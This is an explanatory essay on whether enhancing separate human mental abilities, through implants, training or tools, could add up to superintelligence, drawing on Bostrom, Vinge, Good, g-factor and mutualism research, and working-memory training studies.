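# Enhancing human intelligence as a route to superintelligence: do stronger separate abilities make a mind superior overall?

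## What would it mean to reach superintelligence by enhancing people?

Intelligence augmentation means improving a person's mental abilities through training, biological changes, implants or external tools. Superintelligence means an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Some writers expect that people who kept improving their mental abilities would eventually become superintelligent. Others expect that such people would become brilliant at a few things and remain ordinary at the rest. Still others think a superintelligence would be a different kind of being, which no amount of improvement to a human mind would produce.

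A thought experiment by the philosopher Susan Schneider illustrates the disagreement. *Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) sets it in 2045, when a customer walks into the Center for Mind Design, a shop that sells brain enhancements. "Zen Garden" gives the meditative states of a Zen master. "Human Calculator" gives the mathematical abilities of a savant, a person with an extraordinary skill in one area alongside a developmental or cognitive disability. The shop may soon offer "Merge", a bundle that would gradually augment all of the customer's mental functions and move them to the cloud over five years. Schneider uses the shop mainly to ask whether the buyer would still be the same person afterwards.

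Suppose the customer buys only Human Calculator and, as the name suggests, can now multiply two eight-digit numbers in her head. We cannot tell from the menu description what else about her has changed. Nothing else may have, in which case she has gained roughly what a pocket calculator would have given her. The gain might spread a little, so that she follows a physics lecture more easily because the sums no longer slow her down, or notices that a budget does not add up. It might spread much further, into algebra and probability and from there into her judgement about risks. Numbers might also crowd out other things that she used to attend to.

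### What the two terms cover

Augmentation includes much more than implants like Human Calculator. Turner and Schneider's examples include education, mental strategies, drugs, phones, diaries, genetic changes, and uploading a mind to a computer, which they call highly speculative. They distinguish enhancement from therapy, which corrects a problem, but note that some writers reject the distinction.

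It is harder to say how broad a gain must be. The American engineer Douglas Engelbart wanted to increase a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. His *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) excludes "isolated clever tricks that help in particular situations". Human Calculator on its own hardly meets that standard, but it meets the looser definition at the start of this section because it improves at least one mental ability.

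The definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, quote his wording, which applies to "any intellect" and so could include an enhanced person. In an interview with Horgan, in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, Schneider described a superintelligence as a hypothetical machine that outthinks humans in every respect, which rules out an enhanced person. Bostrom's definition suits a question about people better, but it is still demanding because it requires exceeding humans in virtually all domains. Someone who calculates better than anyone alive does so in only one domain, or perhaps a handful.

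The reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, whether or not it is faster. Human Calculator seems to fit the speed form, but only for one task. The forms suit different problems, though Bostrom thinks each could eventually give rise to the others, so all three could accomplish the same things.

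Reaching superintelligence by enhancing people could mean that enhanced people become superintelligent themselves, or that they use their better minds to build a superintelligent machine. Bostrom has the second meaning in mind. In The Conversation, he called enhancing human biology perhaps the most attractive path to machine superintelligence, and an indirect one. He did not expect people to keep up with the machines, because he thinks computing hardware has far higher limits than any biological brain. Most of the dispute over separate abilities concerns the first meaning.

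### What an IQ score can express

Discussions of enhancement often state gains in IQ points. An IQ score compares a person's results on a set of mental tests with those of other people of about the same age. Test makers adjust the raw results to fit a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (SD) of 15 points. The SD measures how spread out the scores are, and about two thirds of people score within one SD of the average. The curve also determines how rare any given score is.

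| Distance above average | IQ | People at or above it | Expected number among 8 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +2 SD | 130 | 1 in 44 | about 180 million |
| +4 SD | 160 | 1 in 32,000 | about 250,000 |
| +6 SD | 190 | 1 in 1 billion | about 8 |

Each step of two SDs is the same size on the scale, but it reduces the number of people by a much larger factor than the step before. The figures in the lower rows are also much less certain than those in the top row. If a test maker tries a new test on 2,000 people, about 45 should score above 130, which is enough to check that the score means what it should. Most likely none will score above 160. The test maker would need to test roughly a billion people to expect one score above 190, so the figure of eight people in the world is calculated from the curve and nobody has counted them.

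At still higher scores, IQ stops being meaningful even as a measure of rarity. An IQ of 205, or +7 SD, would correspond to one person in roughly 780 billion, several times as many people as have ever lived. Nor can such a score be read as an amount of ability, because the scale ranks people and has no unit of ability. A score of 160 is not twice a score of 80 in any sense that a psychologist could measure. A forecast that some intervention would produce an IQ of 250 is therefore an extrapolation from a statistical model. It may be sensible, and may even be grounds for expecting the resulting person to be very clever, but nobody knows what that person could do.

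Enhancement can also make IQ scores misleading, even well within the normal range. A few puzzles can indicate a person's wider ability only because ordinary people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, and that nobody should conclude from this that the models have human-level general intelligence. They argue that the puzzles, at best, correlate with a wider capacity in one species. The same doubt applies to the customer's score. Many IQ tests include mental arithmetic, so her total would rise after the purchase even if nothing else about her had changed, and it would mislead anyone who read it in the usual way.

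### From the intelligence amplifier to the singularity

The idea of amplifying intelligence started with machines outside the head. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby thought human intelligence severely limited and saw little hope in waiting for some superintelligent leader. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) compared intelligence with physical strength, where the great advance came from the steam engine, which let a small effort at the controls direct a much larger force, rather than from breeding stronger labourers. In his account, intelligence is basically the selection of a good answer from many possible ones. Time's *Science* page quoted him as saying that "any random sequence, if long enough, will contain all the answers". An amplifier would thus need one part that generates candidate answers and another that picks among them better than its designer could.

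Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* illustrates this with chess. If a programmer writes down every good move in advance, the computer can't play better than the programmer. If the computer instead works through more alternatives, records what succeeded and improves its choices, it can become better than the programmer. The programmer can then use the computer to produce better chess, but has not become a better player.

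In 1960, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a partnership he called "man-computer symbiosis", in which people would set goals and judge results while computers did the routine work. Two years later, Engelbart went further and treated the person and the tools as one system. He named four means by which a culture extends what people can do with their basic capabilities: artifacts, language, methods of working, and the training that makes the other three usable. In one of his examples, an architect designs a building at a computer screen and has the machine work out when glare from a window would blind drivers. Engelbart doubted that a lack of raw intelligence held most people back, and he expected one improvement to lead to others. His research strategy was to pursue the quickest gains first and use the added effectiveness to achieve the next ones.

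In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good described a much more abrupt version of that loop. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

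Good wrote about machines, but the logic of his argument does not require one. A designer at the Center for Mind Design could buy an enhancement that made her better at designing enhancements, then design a better one and buy that too. *Biointelligence Explosion* describes a similar loop in genetic engineering, in which each generation designs a more capable one. This loop would be slower than one run by machines. The essay allows hundreds and perhaps thousands of years for it, because each generation must grow up before it can design the next.

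In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which the old ways of anticipating the future would fail. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The routes he listed included superhumanly intelligent computers, interfaces intimate enough to make their users superhumanly intelligent, and biological improvement of the human intellect. While others discussed only AI, he also considered Intelligence Amplification, an older name for intelligence augmentation, which he applied mainly to networks and interfaces. He thought it was very likely the easier route because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans. He also guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. If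 he was right, a person could reach the maximum score on these tests while still well below the level he would have called superhuman.

### Three questions that people run together

An argument from Human Calculator to superintelligence requires three separate claims, and it is easy to move from one to the next without noticing.

One concerns transfer, which is improvement in abilities that a person did not train or enhance. Psychologists call transfer near when those abilities resemble the enhanced one and far when they do not. It would be near transfer if the customer's new skill also improved their algebra, and far transfer if it improved their judgement about whom to trust. People who are better at one kind of mental task tend to be better at others, which makes far transfer look plausible but does not establish it, because the correlation could have causes that an implant would not change.

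Suppose that enhancing one ability does not improve any other, and that a person enhances her memory, then her attention, language skills and social perception, until she has enhanced every ability she can. She might then be superior overall, if general superiority is just a matter of being better at enough things. But she might also have no better idea than before of what to do with her abilities, because whether they work together is a separate matter from how good each one is.

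The last question is about the boundary between human intelligence and superintelligence. Bostrom's wording leaves it blurred, since "greatly" and "virtually all" have no exact values and reasonable people would apply them differently to a borderline case. The more interesting question is whether a mind at some point becomes able to do things that no increase in its existing abilities would have allowed, which would make the difference one of kind, not just degree.

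The answer to one of these questions need not settle the others. Even without transfer between abilities, the customer might reach superintelligence by buying every ability separately. Biology might also stop her far short of it despite strong transfer. And she could cross a real boundary in small steps, just as water heated one degree at a time still boils.

On the gradual view, intelligence is a collection of abilities, each of which comes in degrees. If enough of them improve by enough, the person's overall performance improves too, especially if each gain makes the next easier, as Engelbart hoped. He wrote that the human mind "neither learns nor acts by large leaps" and that people solve problems far too large for them by breaking the work into manageable steps. In her conversation with Horgan, Schneider described even generality as a matter of degree, saying that mice and cuttlefish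 have some of it and that future systems might have more than humans do. Superintelligence is then the far end of a continuum, and the customer took a first step toward it when she bought Human Calculator. The view is plausible from everyday experience, since a child grows up to be a physicist without at any point turning into a different sort of creature.

On the different-being view, she could keep improving forever and still be only a very impressive human. Vinge called a mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's life. He thought "strong superhumanity" would differ from our minds about as profoundly as ours differ from a dog's, and he expected such minds to copy and merge parts of themselves and to communicate much faster than speech allows. Higher scores on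 human tests do not obviously lead to any of that. Yet Vinge also proposed amplification as a route to the singularity, and he imagined a later self that contains everything the original person was and vastly more. Someone who holds the different-being view can therefore accept that an enhanced person might become such a being, but not that she could do it by getting better and better at the things people already do.

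## Why do mental abilities rise and fall together?

The British psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. Later researchers have repeatedly found the same pattern in different populations and with very different tests. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at completing visual patterns and repeating digits backwards, though these tasks seem to have little in common.

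Psychologists measure this tendency with correlations. If two tests have a correlation of 1, a person's score on one predicts their score on the other exactly, while at 0 it doesn't help predict it. Pairs of mental tests mostly fall well between the two. The general factor, or g, is the statistical factor that captures what the scores have in common. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a single component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance, or differences between people's scores. For ten tests, that corresponds to an average correlation of about .33 to .56.

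### How a higher total can hide a narrow gain

The simplest model of these correlations divides each test score into two parts:

score = loading × g + a part specific to the test

A test's loading is its correlation with g. The specific part of its score covers everything the test does not share with the others, including luck on the day. *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* (Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey, 2025) reports loadings for 17,979 American children between kindergarten and fifth grade, ranging from .44 for sorting cards by rules that change to .89 for mathematics.

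If ten tests each have a loading of .7 on g, any two of them correlate at .7 × .7 = .49, which is realistic, and people's average scores over the ten correlate with g at about .95. So for ordinary people, the average is an excellent guide to g.

Suppose the Human Calculator implant raises a customer's arithmetic score by 5 SD by improving only the ability specific to that test, leaving g unchanged. Her average over the ten tests rises by 0.5 of a single test's SD. People's averages vary less than their scores on a single test, because strengths and weaknesses partly cancel out, so the SD of the average is about 0.74 of a single test's SD. Her average has risen by 0.68 of its own SD, or 10 IQ points, although nine of her ten abilities have not changed. Raising g by 5 SD would instead raise her score on every test by 3.5 SD.

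| Change | Arithmetic | Each of the other nine tests | Average, in IQ points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic alone rises by 5 SD | +5 SD | no change | +10 |
| g rises by 0.7 SD | +0.5 SD | +0.5 SD | +10 |
| g rises by 5 SD | +3.5 SD | +3.5 SD | +71 |

Someone who saw only the total score could not tell whether a person had become spectacularly good at calculation or slightly better at everything. The correlation of .95 does not rule out this problem, because it describes people without enhancements.

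Average IQ scores rose substantially during the twentieth century, which psychologists call the Flynn effect. According to *To g or Not to g*, the gains tended to be larger on problems that need no prior knowledge than on tests of acquired knowledge. Some researchers call the rise "hollow" because they think people improved at particular subtests without becoming more intelligent. Others expect uneven gains because, they argue, better living conditions let people specialise.

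Correlations alone can't settle that dispute, because they reflect differences between people and don't depend on the average score. If everyone's arithmetic score rose by 5 standard deviations, every correlation would stay the same. *Generational IQ Test Score Changes and the Positive Manifold of Intelligence* reports a less extreme case among Austrian Air Force pilots and air traffic controllers, whose scores rose on 11 of 12 subtests between 1992 and 2016 while the correlations among the subtests did not weaken.

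### Four explanations of the correlation

The factor model describes the correlations but doesn't explain them. Psychologists have proposed at least four explanations, which differ on what would happen to the customer's other abilities.

Spearman thought people differ in a kind of mental energy they use in every task. Later candidates for a common cause include processing speed, brain size, neural efficiency and working memory (the capacity to hold and manipulate information in mind). Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) point out in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* that there is ample evidence that these factors matter, but researchers have not agreed on any of them as the single cause. If there is a common cause, separate abilities rise together without acting on one another. Human Calculator would then leave the customer's other abilities unchanged. To improve them all,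 the Center for Mind Design would have to find and enhance the common cause.

Another British psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, thought the correlations could arise without any common cause. In his sampling theory, each test draws on many small, independent processes, or "bonds", and two tests correlate because they share some of them. If each test uses 100 equally important bonds and the two share 50, they correlate at .5. Improving all the bonds behind one test equally, enough to raise its score by 5 SD, would also raise the other score by 2.5 SD. A device that did the first task without changing the bonds would not raise the other score at all. Under this theory, then, enhancing one ability could improve another a lot or not at all, depending on how the enhancement works.

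Sampling theory never won much support. Van der Maas and colleagues list three objections, which they credit to Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. Some very narrow tests load highly on g, although a narrow test should draw on few bonds. Scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, while some apparently unrelated tests correlate highly. Brain damage sometimes impairs a very specific ability, whereas losing shared bonds should weaken many abilities at once.

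Van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism instead, which they took from models of ecosystems. Their idea is that abilities help one another grow. A child with a better short-term memory develops better strategies, for instance, and better strategies make more efficient use of memory. In their model, each ability grows according to this equation:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, aᵢ sets how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is the level at which it would stop growing by itself, mainly for biological reasons. The sum runs over all the other abilities, and Mᵢⱼ is the amount of help that ability j gives to ability i. Growth stops when

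xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

which means that each ability ends up above its own limit by an amount that depends on the others.

To see whether this could produce the familiar correlations, they simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. The limits of the abilities were independent, so there was no common cause, and every M was .05. The final scores correlated at about .5, and a single general factor fit them well. When the team removed the help between abilities and gave the simulated people correlated limits instead, the correlations and the factor looked much the same. So test scores from a single occasion may not be enough to tell whether g is a cause or a by-product.

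If each ability helps every other with a strength of .05, an enhancement that raised one of them by 5 SD would eventually raise each of the other fifteen by about 0.8 SD. This is useful, but it's only a third of the gain someone would expect from reading the correlation of .5 as an effect. Even 0.8 SD may overstate the gain for the customer, because the model describes development and she is an adult. If her implant simply delivers answers, it may also give her other abilities none of the help that learning arithmetic would have given them. Some abilities might even suffer, since van der Maas and colleagues allow for competition between abilities. In their example, becoming a chess expert may leave no time for other specialities.

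The equation also allows runaway growth. With 16 abilities, if every M exceeds 1/15, or about .067, all the abilities grow forever. The ecologist Robert May called the equivalent in nature an "orgy of mutual benefaction". It resembles an extreme version of Engelbart's hope that each improvement would lead to others. Van der Maas and colleagues reasonably treat this case as unrealistic, because people's abilities level off.

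Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, gives Thomson's idea more structure. Most test items require several mental processes. Some handle only one kind of content, such as words or images, while others, called executive processes, control attention and are useful for almost any content. As *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains, the theory includes no process that every item requires, and therefore no general ability. Tests correlate because they draw on overlapping executive processes.

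According to *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, the theory holds that a person can make up for a weak content-specific process with others from the same domain, but can't make up for a weak executive process with stronger ones. The weakest executive process therefore acts as a bottleneck. As a rough illustration, suppose that solving a puzzle takes three independent executive steps. Someone who completes them with probabilities of .9, .9 and .4 solves the puzzle 32% of the time. Perfecting both strong steps raises that to only 40%, whereas improving the weak step to .9 raises it to 73%.

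Human Calculator would then help with numerical problems and little else. Enhancing an executive process could help much more widely, but only until some other process became the bottleneck. An experiment in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* fits this picture. Scores on matrix puzzles, in which people work out the missing part of a pattern, fell when the experimenters put an extra load on the executive part of working memory, but not when they put extra loads on the stores for sounds and images. However, the experiment impaired the executive process, and improving it may not have the opposite effect.

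### Do abilities help one another grow?

Mutualism predicts that people who start out better at one ability will improve more at the other. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood*, gave 785 people aged 14 to 24 a vocabulary test and a matrix test of reasoning, and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. Mutualism fit the results much better than a model in which g drives both abilities or one in which reasoning helps vocabulary but not the reverse. The effects were modest, at .20 from vocabulary to gains in reasoning and .14 from reasoning to gains in vocabulary. These correspond to about 4% and 2% of the differences in how much people gained.

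The pattern also appears in younger samples. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) replicated it in 227 children aged 6 to 8. *Mutualistic Coupling of Vocabulary and Non-verbal Reasoning in Children With and Without Language Disorder* reports effects of .13 to .28 between the ages of 7 and 13.

All this may be a statistical artefact. Suppose two people get the same score on a reasoning test, but one has a much larger vocabulary. Because the abilities correlate, the person with the larger vocabulary is probably the better reasoner and scored below her usual level. She will probably score higher next time, even if neither person has improved. An analysis that compares people with equal starting scores will then make her vocabulary look like the cause of the gain.

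Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues (2023), in *Dangers of Including Outcome at Baseline as a Covariate in Latent Change Score Models*, reanalysed the data from the 2017 study. Without the adjustment for starting scores, the effect of vocabulary on gains in reasoning went from .20 to −.02. They also ran the adjusted analysis backwards in time, where a real benefit should have changed sign. The effects shrank and were no longer significant, but they stayed positive. However, the mutualism equation gives a reason to adjust for the starting score, since growth slows as an ability nears its limit, and this slowdown could hide a real benefit. Still, the effect depends on the choice between two defensible models, so it is weak evidence that one ability improves the other.

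Ren and colleagues tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times and concluded that associative learning and fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems) reinforce each other. Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026) challenged this conclusion in *Inconclusive Mutually Reinforcing Effects Between Associative Learning and Fluid Intelligence*. They could not obtain the data, so they simulated scores with the same correlations and fitted five models to them. Only the type of model that Ren's team had used showed a benefit, but only from associative learning to fluid intelligence. A model of change showed no effect in either direction, and a model with no direct influence between the two abilities also fit very well.

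If abilities start out unrelated and gradually help one another, their correlations might be expected to strengthen as children grow up. In *Dynamic Mutualism Versus g Factor Theory* (2013), Gilles Gignac used data from 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90 and found only a weak increase up to about age 10, much or all of which came from differences in the number of subtests. Bardach and colleagues also found no clear trend in loadings on g between kindergarten and fifth grade. The part specific to each subject did grow in their data, which suggests that schooling and interests make children's abilities more distinct without weakening what they share. These results count somewhat against mutualism, but van der Maas and colleagues could accommodate them, because with M at .065 their simulated correlations reached full strength before the abilities themselves had grown much.

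*Beyond Structure and Change*, a recent study of how children's thinking develops, complicates every account. It found that g described the differences between children well but did not organise the changes within each child. Influences between abilities varied with the child and the phase of development. In some phases, higher-order reasoning mattered more than executive control, the bottleneck that process overlap theory might suggest. But all of these studies only observed how abilities differed or changed. None enhanced one ability to see how the others would respond, which training experiments test more directly.

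### Why the best in one ability are seldom the best in another

When two abilities are only modestly correlated, the person who is best at one in a large group is unlikely to be best at the other. Vocabulary and reasoning correlated at about .37 in the data that Sorjonen and colleagues reanalysed. Suppose the same correlation holds in a town of 10,000 people whose scores follow bell curves. The best reasoner in town will be about 3.9 SD above average in reasoning. The best guess for her vocabulary is .37 times that, or 1.4 SD above average. Roughly 750 of her neighbours would have better vocabularies, and the chance that hers is the best in town is less than 1%. If the correlation were .7, about 35 people would still typically be ahead of her in vocabulary.

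This requires no trade-off between the abilities. To come top in reasoning, a person needs both a high g and an unusually favourable specific part, and the specific part does not improve her vocabulary. In the ten-test example, someone 4 SD above average in g would score 2.8 SD above average on a typical test, around 3.9 on her best and around 1.7 on her worst. About 1 person in 44 scores at least 2 SD above average on any given test, but only about 1 in 20,000 does so on all ten.

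History's great mathematicians and chess players are therefore poor evidence about what an enhanced mind would be like overall. Most of them happened to have both a high general level and an extreme specific one, and the correlations would lead us to expect such uneven profiles. A customer who bought all ten enhancements separately would be much more unusual. If each enhancement raised one test by 5 SD through its specific part, her average score would rise by 6.8 of its own SDs, or about 100 IQ points. If she had started at the average, she would probably outscore everyone alive, even though her g had not changed.

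### Do the correlations weaken among high scorers?

Spearman also noticed that test scores correlated less strongly among typically developing children than among children with special educational needs. Psychologists call this Spearman's law of diminishing returns. If it holds across the whole range of ability, general ability predicts particular abilities less well among very able people, and the estimates above overstate how broad their talents are.

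The differences researchers report are usually small. *Diminishing Returns as a Function of the Association Between Within-individual Average Performance and Variance* describes an analysis of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren, divided into high and low scorers on a verbal reasoning test. A single component accounted for 36.2% of the variance in seven other tests among the high scorers and 43.6% among the low scorers, which corresponds to average correlations of roughly .26 and .34.

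It isn't clear how general the effect is. Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, found support for it in a meta-analysis of 408 studies from a hundred years of research. However, according to *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, only a little more than half of those studies directly confirmed it. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant Evidence for Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns in Middle Childhood*, tested British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10. The correlations were weaker in the more able half every time, but most of the differences were not statistically significant.

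Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing Returns as a Function of Disturbance*, showed by simulation that illness, low motivation or trouble with the language could also produce the positive results. Someone who is ill on the day of the tests does badly on all of them, which makes the scores of low scorers look more closely related than the underlying abilities are.

Bardach and colleagues used a method that does not require splitting people into groups. They fitted curves to the relation between g and each test, and checked whether the curves flattened as g rose. Of their 34 estimates, 26 showed flattening, two showed the opposite and six showed neither. Most of the effects were small, but they would become large if the curves continued far beyond the children in the sample. The curves fit the range in which nearly all the children scored, so we cannot use them to predict how closely abilities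 would be related at +7 SD. For example, the curve for fifth-grade mathematics would peak about 3.5 SD above the average in g, which would implausibly mean that people got worse at mathematics as their intelligence rose beyond that point.

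## What happens to the rest of the mind when one ability becomes exceptional?

In the late 1970s, the psychologists William Chase and Anders Ericsson began one of the best-known training experiments. They wanted to replicate a 1929 study in which two students had learned to repeat 14 digits after hearing them once. Most people can repeat about seven, a limit psychologists call the digit span. In Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, Ericsson recalled that their recruit, Steve Faloon, was about as typical a Carnegie Mellon undergraduate as they could have hoped to find.

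### The student who could repeat 80 digits

Faloon, whom the published papers call S.F., had average memory and intelligence for a college student. *Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) reports that he practised for about an hour a day, two to five days a week, for over two years. An experimenter read him random digits at one per second, and he repeated them in order. The next sequence was one digit longer if he was correct and one digit shorter if he made a mistake. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) reports that more than 230 hours of practice raised his digit span from 7 to 79. It later passed 80, about four times the highest span in the earlier scientific literature.

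On the fourth day, Faloon told the experimenters that he had reached his limit, but on the fifth his span jumped. He was a very good long-distance runner, and he had begun to hear groups of digits as running times. For example, he remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Some groups can't be times, so he later added ages and dates. He remembered 893 as 89.3 years, a very old man, and 1946 as the year after the Second World War ended. After six months he could code about 95% of the digits he heard, mostly as running times.

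These codes alone could not have taken him to 80 digits. Chase and Ericsson (1979), in *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span*, point out that a person who can hold seven items, each a four-digit time, should get no further than 28 digits. Faloon got stuck even earlier, at 18, when he had three or four groups to keep in order. He got past this by deciding in advance how to arrange the groups: two groups of four digits, two groups of three, and a last few digits that he repeated to himself. When this arrangement was full, he added another level by grouping the groups. Chase and Ericsson call such an arrangement a retrieval structure.

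Two other volunteers show how much Faloon's performance depended on his method. The experimenters taught his system to one of them, also a runner. After about 75 hours, this runner was doing better than Faloon had at the same stage. The other worked alone for about a hundred hours and invented her own codes, in which 9365342 became 3 September 1965 at 3:42 in the afternoon. She never developed a retrieval structure and got no further than about 18 digits.

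After Faloon had practiced for three months, the experimenters switched him from digits to letters, and his span dropped back to about six consonants. There was no near transfer, even though only the symbols had changed. Chase and Ericsson concluded that his short-term memory had not grown. He never put more than five digits in a group, and he almost never tried to repeat more than six to himself. He had learned to store digits quickly in long-term memory, using knowledge he already had.

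Memory span is normally related to scores on intelligence tests, but Faloon's new span no longer indicated his wider ability. His skill was close to what Engelbart called an isolated clever trick, though it changed what he could do with digits in general. By the end he could recall over 90% of the digits from an hour's session, up from almost none at first. The method relied on digits having meanings for him that letters did not have.

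Later research suggests that other people with exceptional memories have done something similar. Chao Lu set a world record by memorising 67,890 decimals of pi, yet Hu, Ericsson and colleagues report in *Superior Self-Paced Memorization of Digits in Spite of a Normal Digit Span* that he had a normal digit span. The psychologists who first tested another memorist, Rajan, thought he had been born with a superior capacity for digits and letters. But according to *Uncovering the structure of a memorist's superior "basic" memory capacity*, his memory for digits came from techniques he acquired during nearly a thousand hours of practice. Ericsson and Charness (1994), in *Expert Performance*, generalised from such cases, arguing that experts acquire skills that get round the basic limits of working memory in their own field, which leaves the limits in place everywhere else.

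### Teaching novices to remember like champions

Memory athletes compete at memorising cards, digits and words. Many use the method of loci, in which they imagine walking a familiar route and leaving a vivid image of each item at a particular place. To recall the list, they imagine walking the route again.

Dresler, Shirer and colleagues (2017), in *Mnemonic training reshapes brain networks to support superior memory*, scanned the brains of 23 of the world's most successful memory athletes. According to the British Neuroscience Association's *How to super-size your memory* (2017), the athletes' brain anatomy was unremarkable, but the connections between regions differed from those in ordinary people. The team then divided 51 novices into three groups. One practised the method of loci for 30 minutes a day over six weeks, another trained working memory, and the third did no training. The method-of-loci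 group went from recalling about 27 of 72 words to about 62. The working-memory group gained about 11 words and the untrained group about 7.

The novices more than doubled their score in only six weeks, and Science News' *Brain training turns recall rookies into memory masters* (2017) reports that their brain activity came to resemble that of the champions. Any lasting skill must change the brain somehow, so this change need not be general, even though it makes the gain look deeper than Faloon's. The test also suited the method, because common words are easy to picture and the experimenters asked for a list. We should not expect the imagined route to help with a chess position or a legal argument.

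The Queensland Brain Institute's *Mnemonics help memory formation and make lasting brain changes* notes that the working-memory group had practised a very challenging task, yet their memory for words improved little. Their training had taught them nothing they could use on the word list. *Mnemonic-trained brain tuning to a regular odd-even pattern subserves digit memory* found that mnemonic training also had narrow effects in children. After they spent 22 days learning to turn digits into images, their short-term memory improved, but the gains did not generalise far.

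### Does training working memory improve reasoning?

A mnemonic works around a person's limited capacity, while working-memory training tries to increase that capacity, which should help with many more tasks. According to the introduction to Redick, Shipstead and colleagues' *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training* (2013), working memory and fluid intelligence share about half of their variance (a correlation of about .7). This overlap made the idea attractive.

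The usual exercise is the dual n-back task. Every three seconds, the trainee hears a letter and sees a square on the screen. If n is 2, she must press one key when the letter matches the one two steps earlier, and another when the square is in the same position as two steps earlier. When she does well, n goes up. Because she has to keep replacing the items in her memory, it is hard to use a fixed code like Faloon's.

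In *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008), Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues had people practise a working-memory task for 8, 12, 17 or 19 sessions of about 25 minutes. Those who trained improved more at completing visual patterns than those who did not, and the researchers reported that more training brought a larger gain. The claim attracted wide attention because fluid intelligence seemed to rise within weeks, when many psychologists thought it hardly changed after childhood.

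Redick and colleagues noticed that this result came from four separate studies, in which some groups had only seven or eight people. The studies used different puzzles and time limits, with one allowing 20 minutes for a test and two others allowing 10 minutes for the same test. Two of the four studies found a gain in reasoning and two did not. The neat relation between training and gain could easily have come from the differences between studies, though this doesn't show that the claim was false.

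The comparison was also a problem, because people who spend a month on brain training may try harder or feel more confident on the final test than people who have only been waiting. An active control group deals with this by training on something else equally demanding. Redick's team gave one group 20 sessions of dual n-back and another 20 sessions of searching for a letter in an increasingly crowded display, a skill that has little to do with working memory. A third group did not train. The 73 young adults in the final sample took 17 tests of reasoning, multitasking, working memory, knowledge and speed before, during and after the training. Both trained groups became much better at their own tasks, but neither improved more than the untrained group on any of the 17 tests.

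Other teams got the same result. In *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, the trainees were still better at the task they had practised six months later but had not improved at anything else. *Dual N-Back Working Memory Training in Healthy Adults* (Lawlor-Savage and Goghari, 2016) tested 57 people aged 30 to 60 and found no benefit to working memory, processing speed or fluid intelligence.

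*Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016) combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications. Its estimates for nonverbal ability in adults appear in *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, which reports another trial that found no transfer. The last column converts these estimates to IQ points.

| Training | Control group | Gain in SDs | Gain in IQ points |
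| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any working-memory training | active | 0.10 | 1.5 |
| Any working-memory training | untreated | 0.20 | 3.0 |
| n-back | active | 0.15 | 2.3 |
| n-back | untreated | 0.26 | 3.9 |

Up to half of the apparent gain disappears when the control group also has a task to do. The rest is doubtful too, because the five largest effects came from studies with fewer than 20 people per group. In four of those five, the control group's scores fell more than the trained group's rose, and nobody has a good reason to think that waiting or practising another task makes people worse at reasoning. Melby-Lervåg and colleagues also found that studies with larger gains in working memory did not have larger gains in other abilities, which is a serious problem for the theory that the first gain causes the second.

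In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019) combined the results of earlier meta-analyses, including some on music lessons, chess, video games and games that involve exercise. Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks. But the average effect on far transfer, meaning improvement in abilities unlike the one trained, was zero once they allowed for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results. The differences between kinds of training and between age groups also disappeared.

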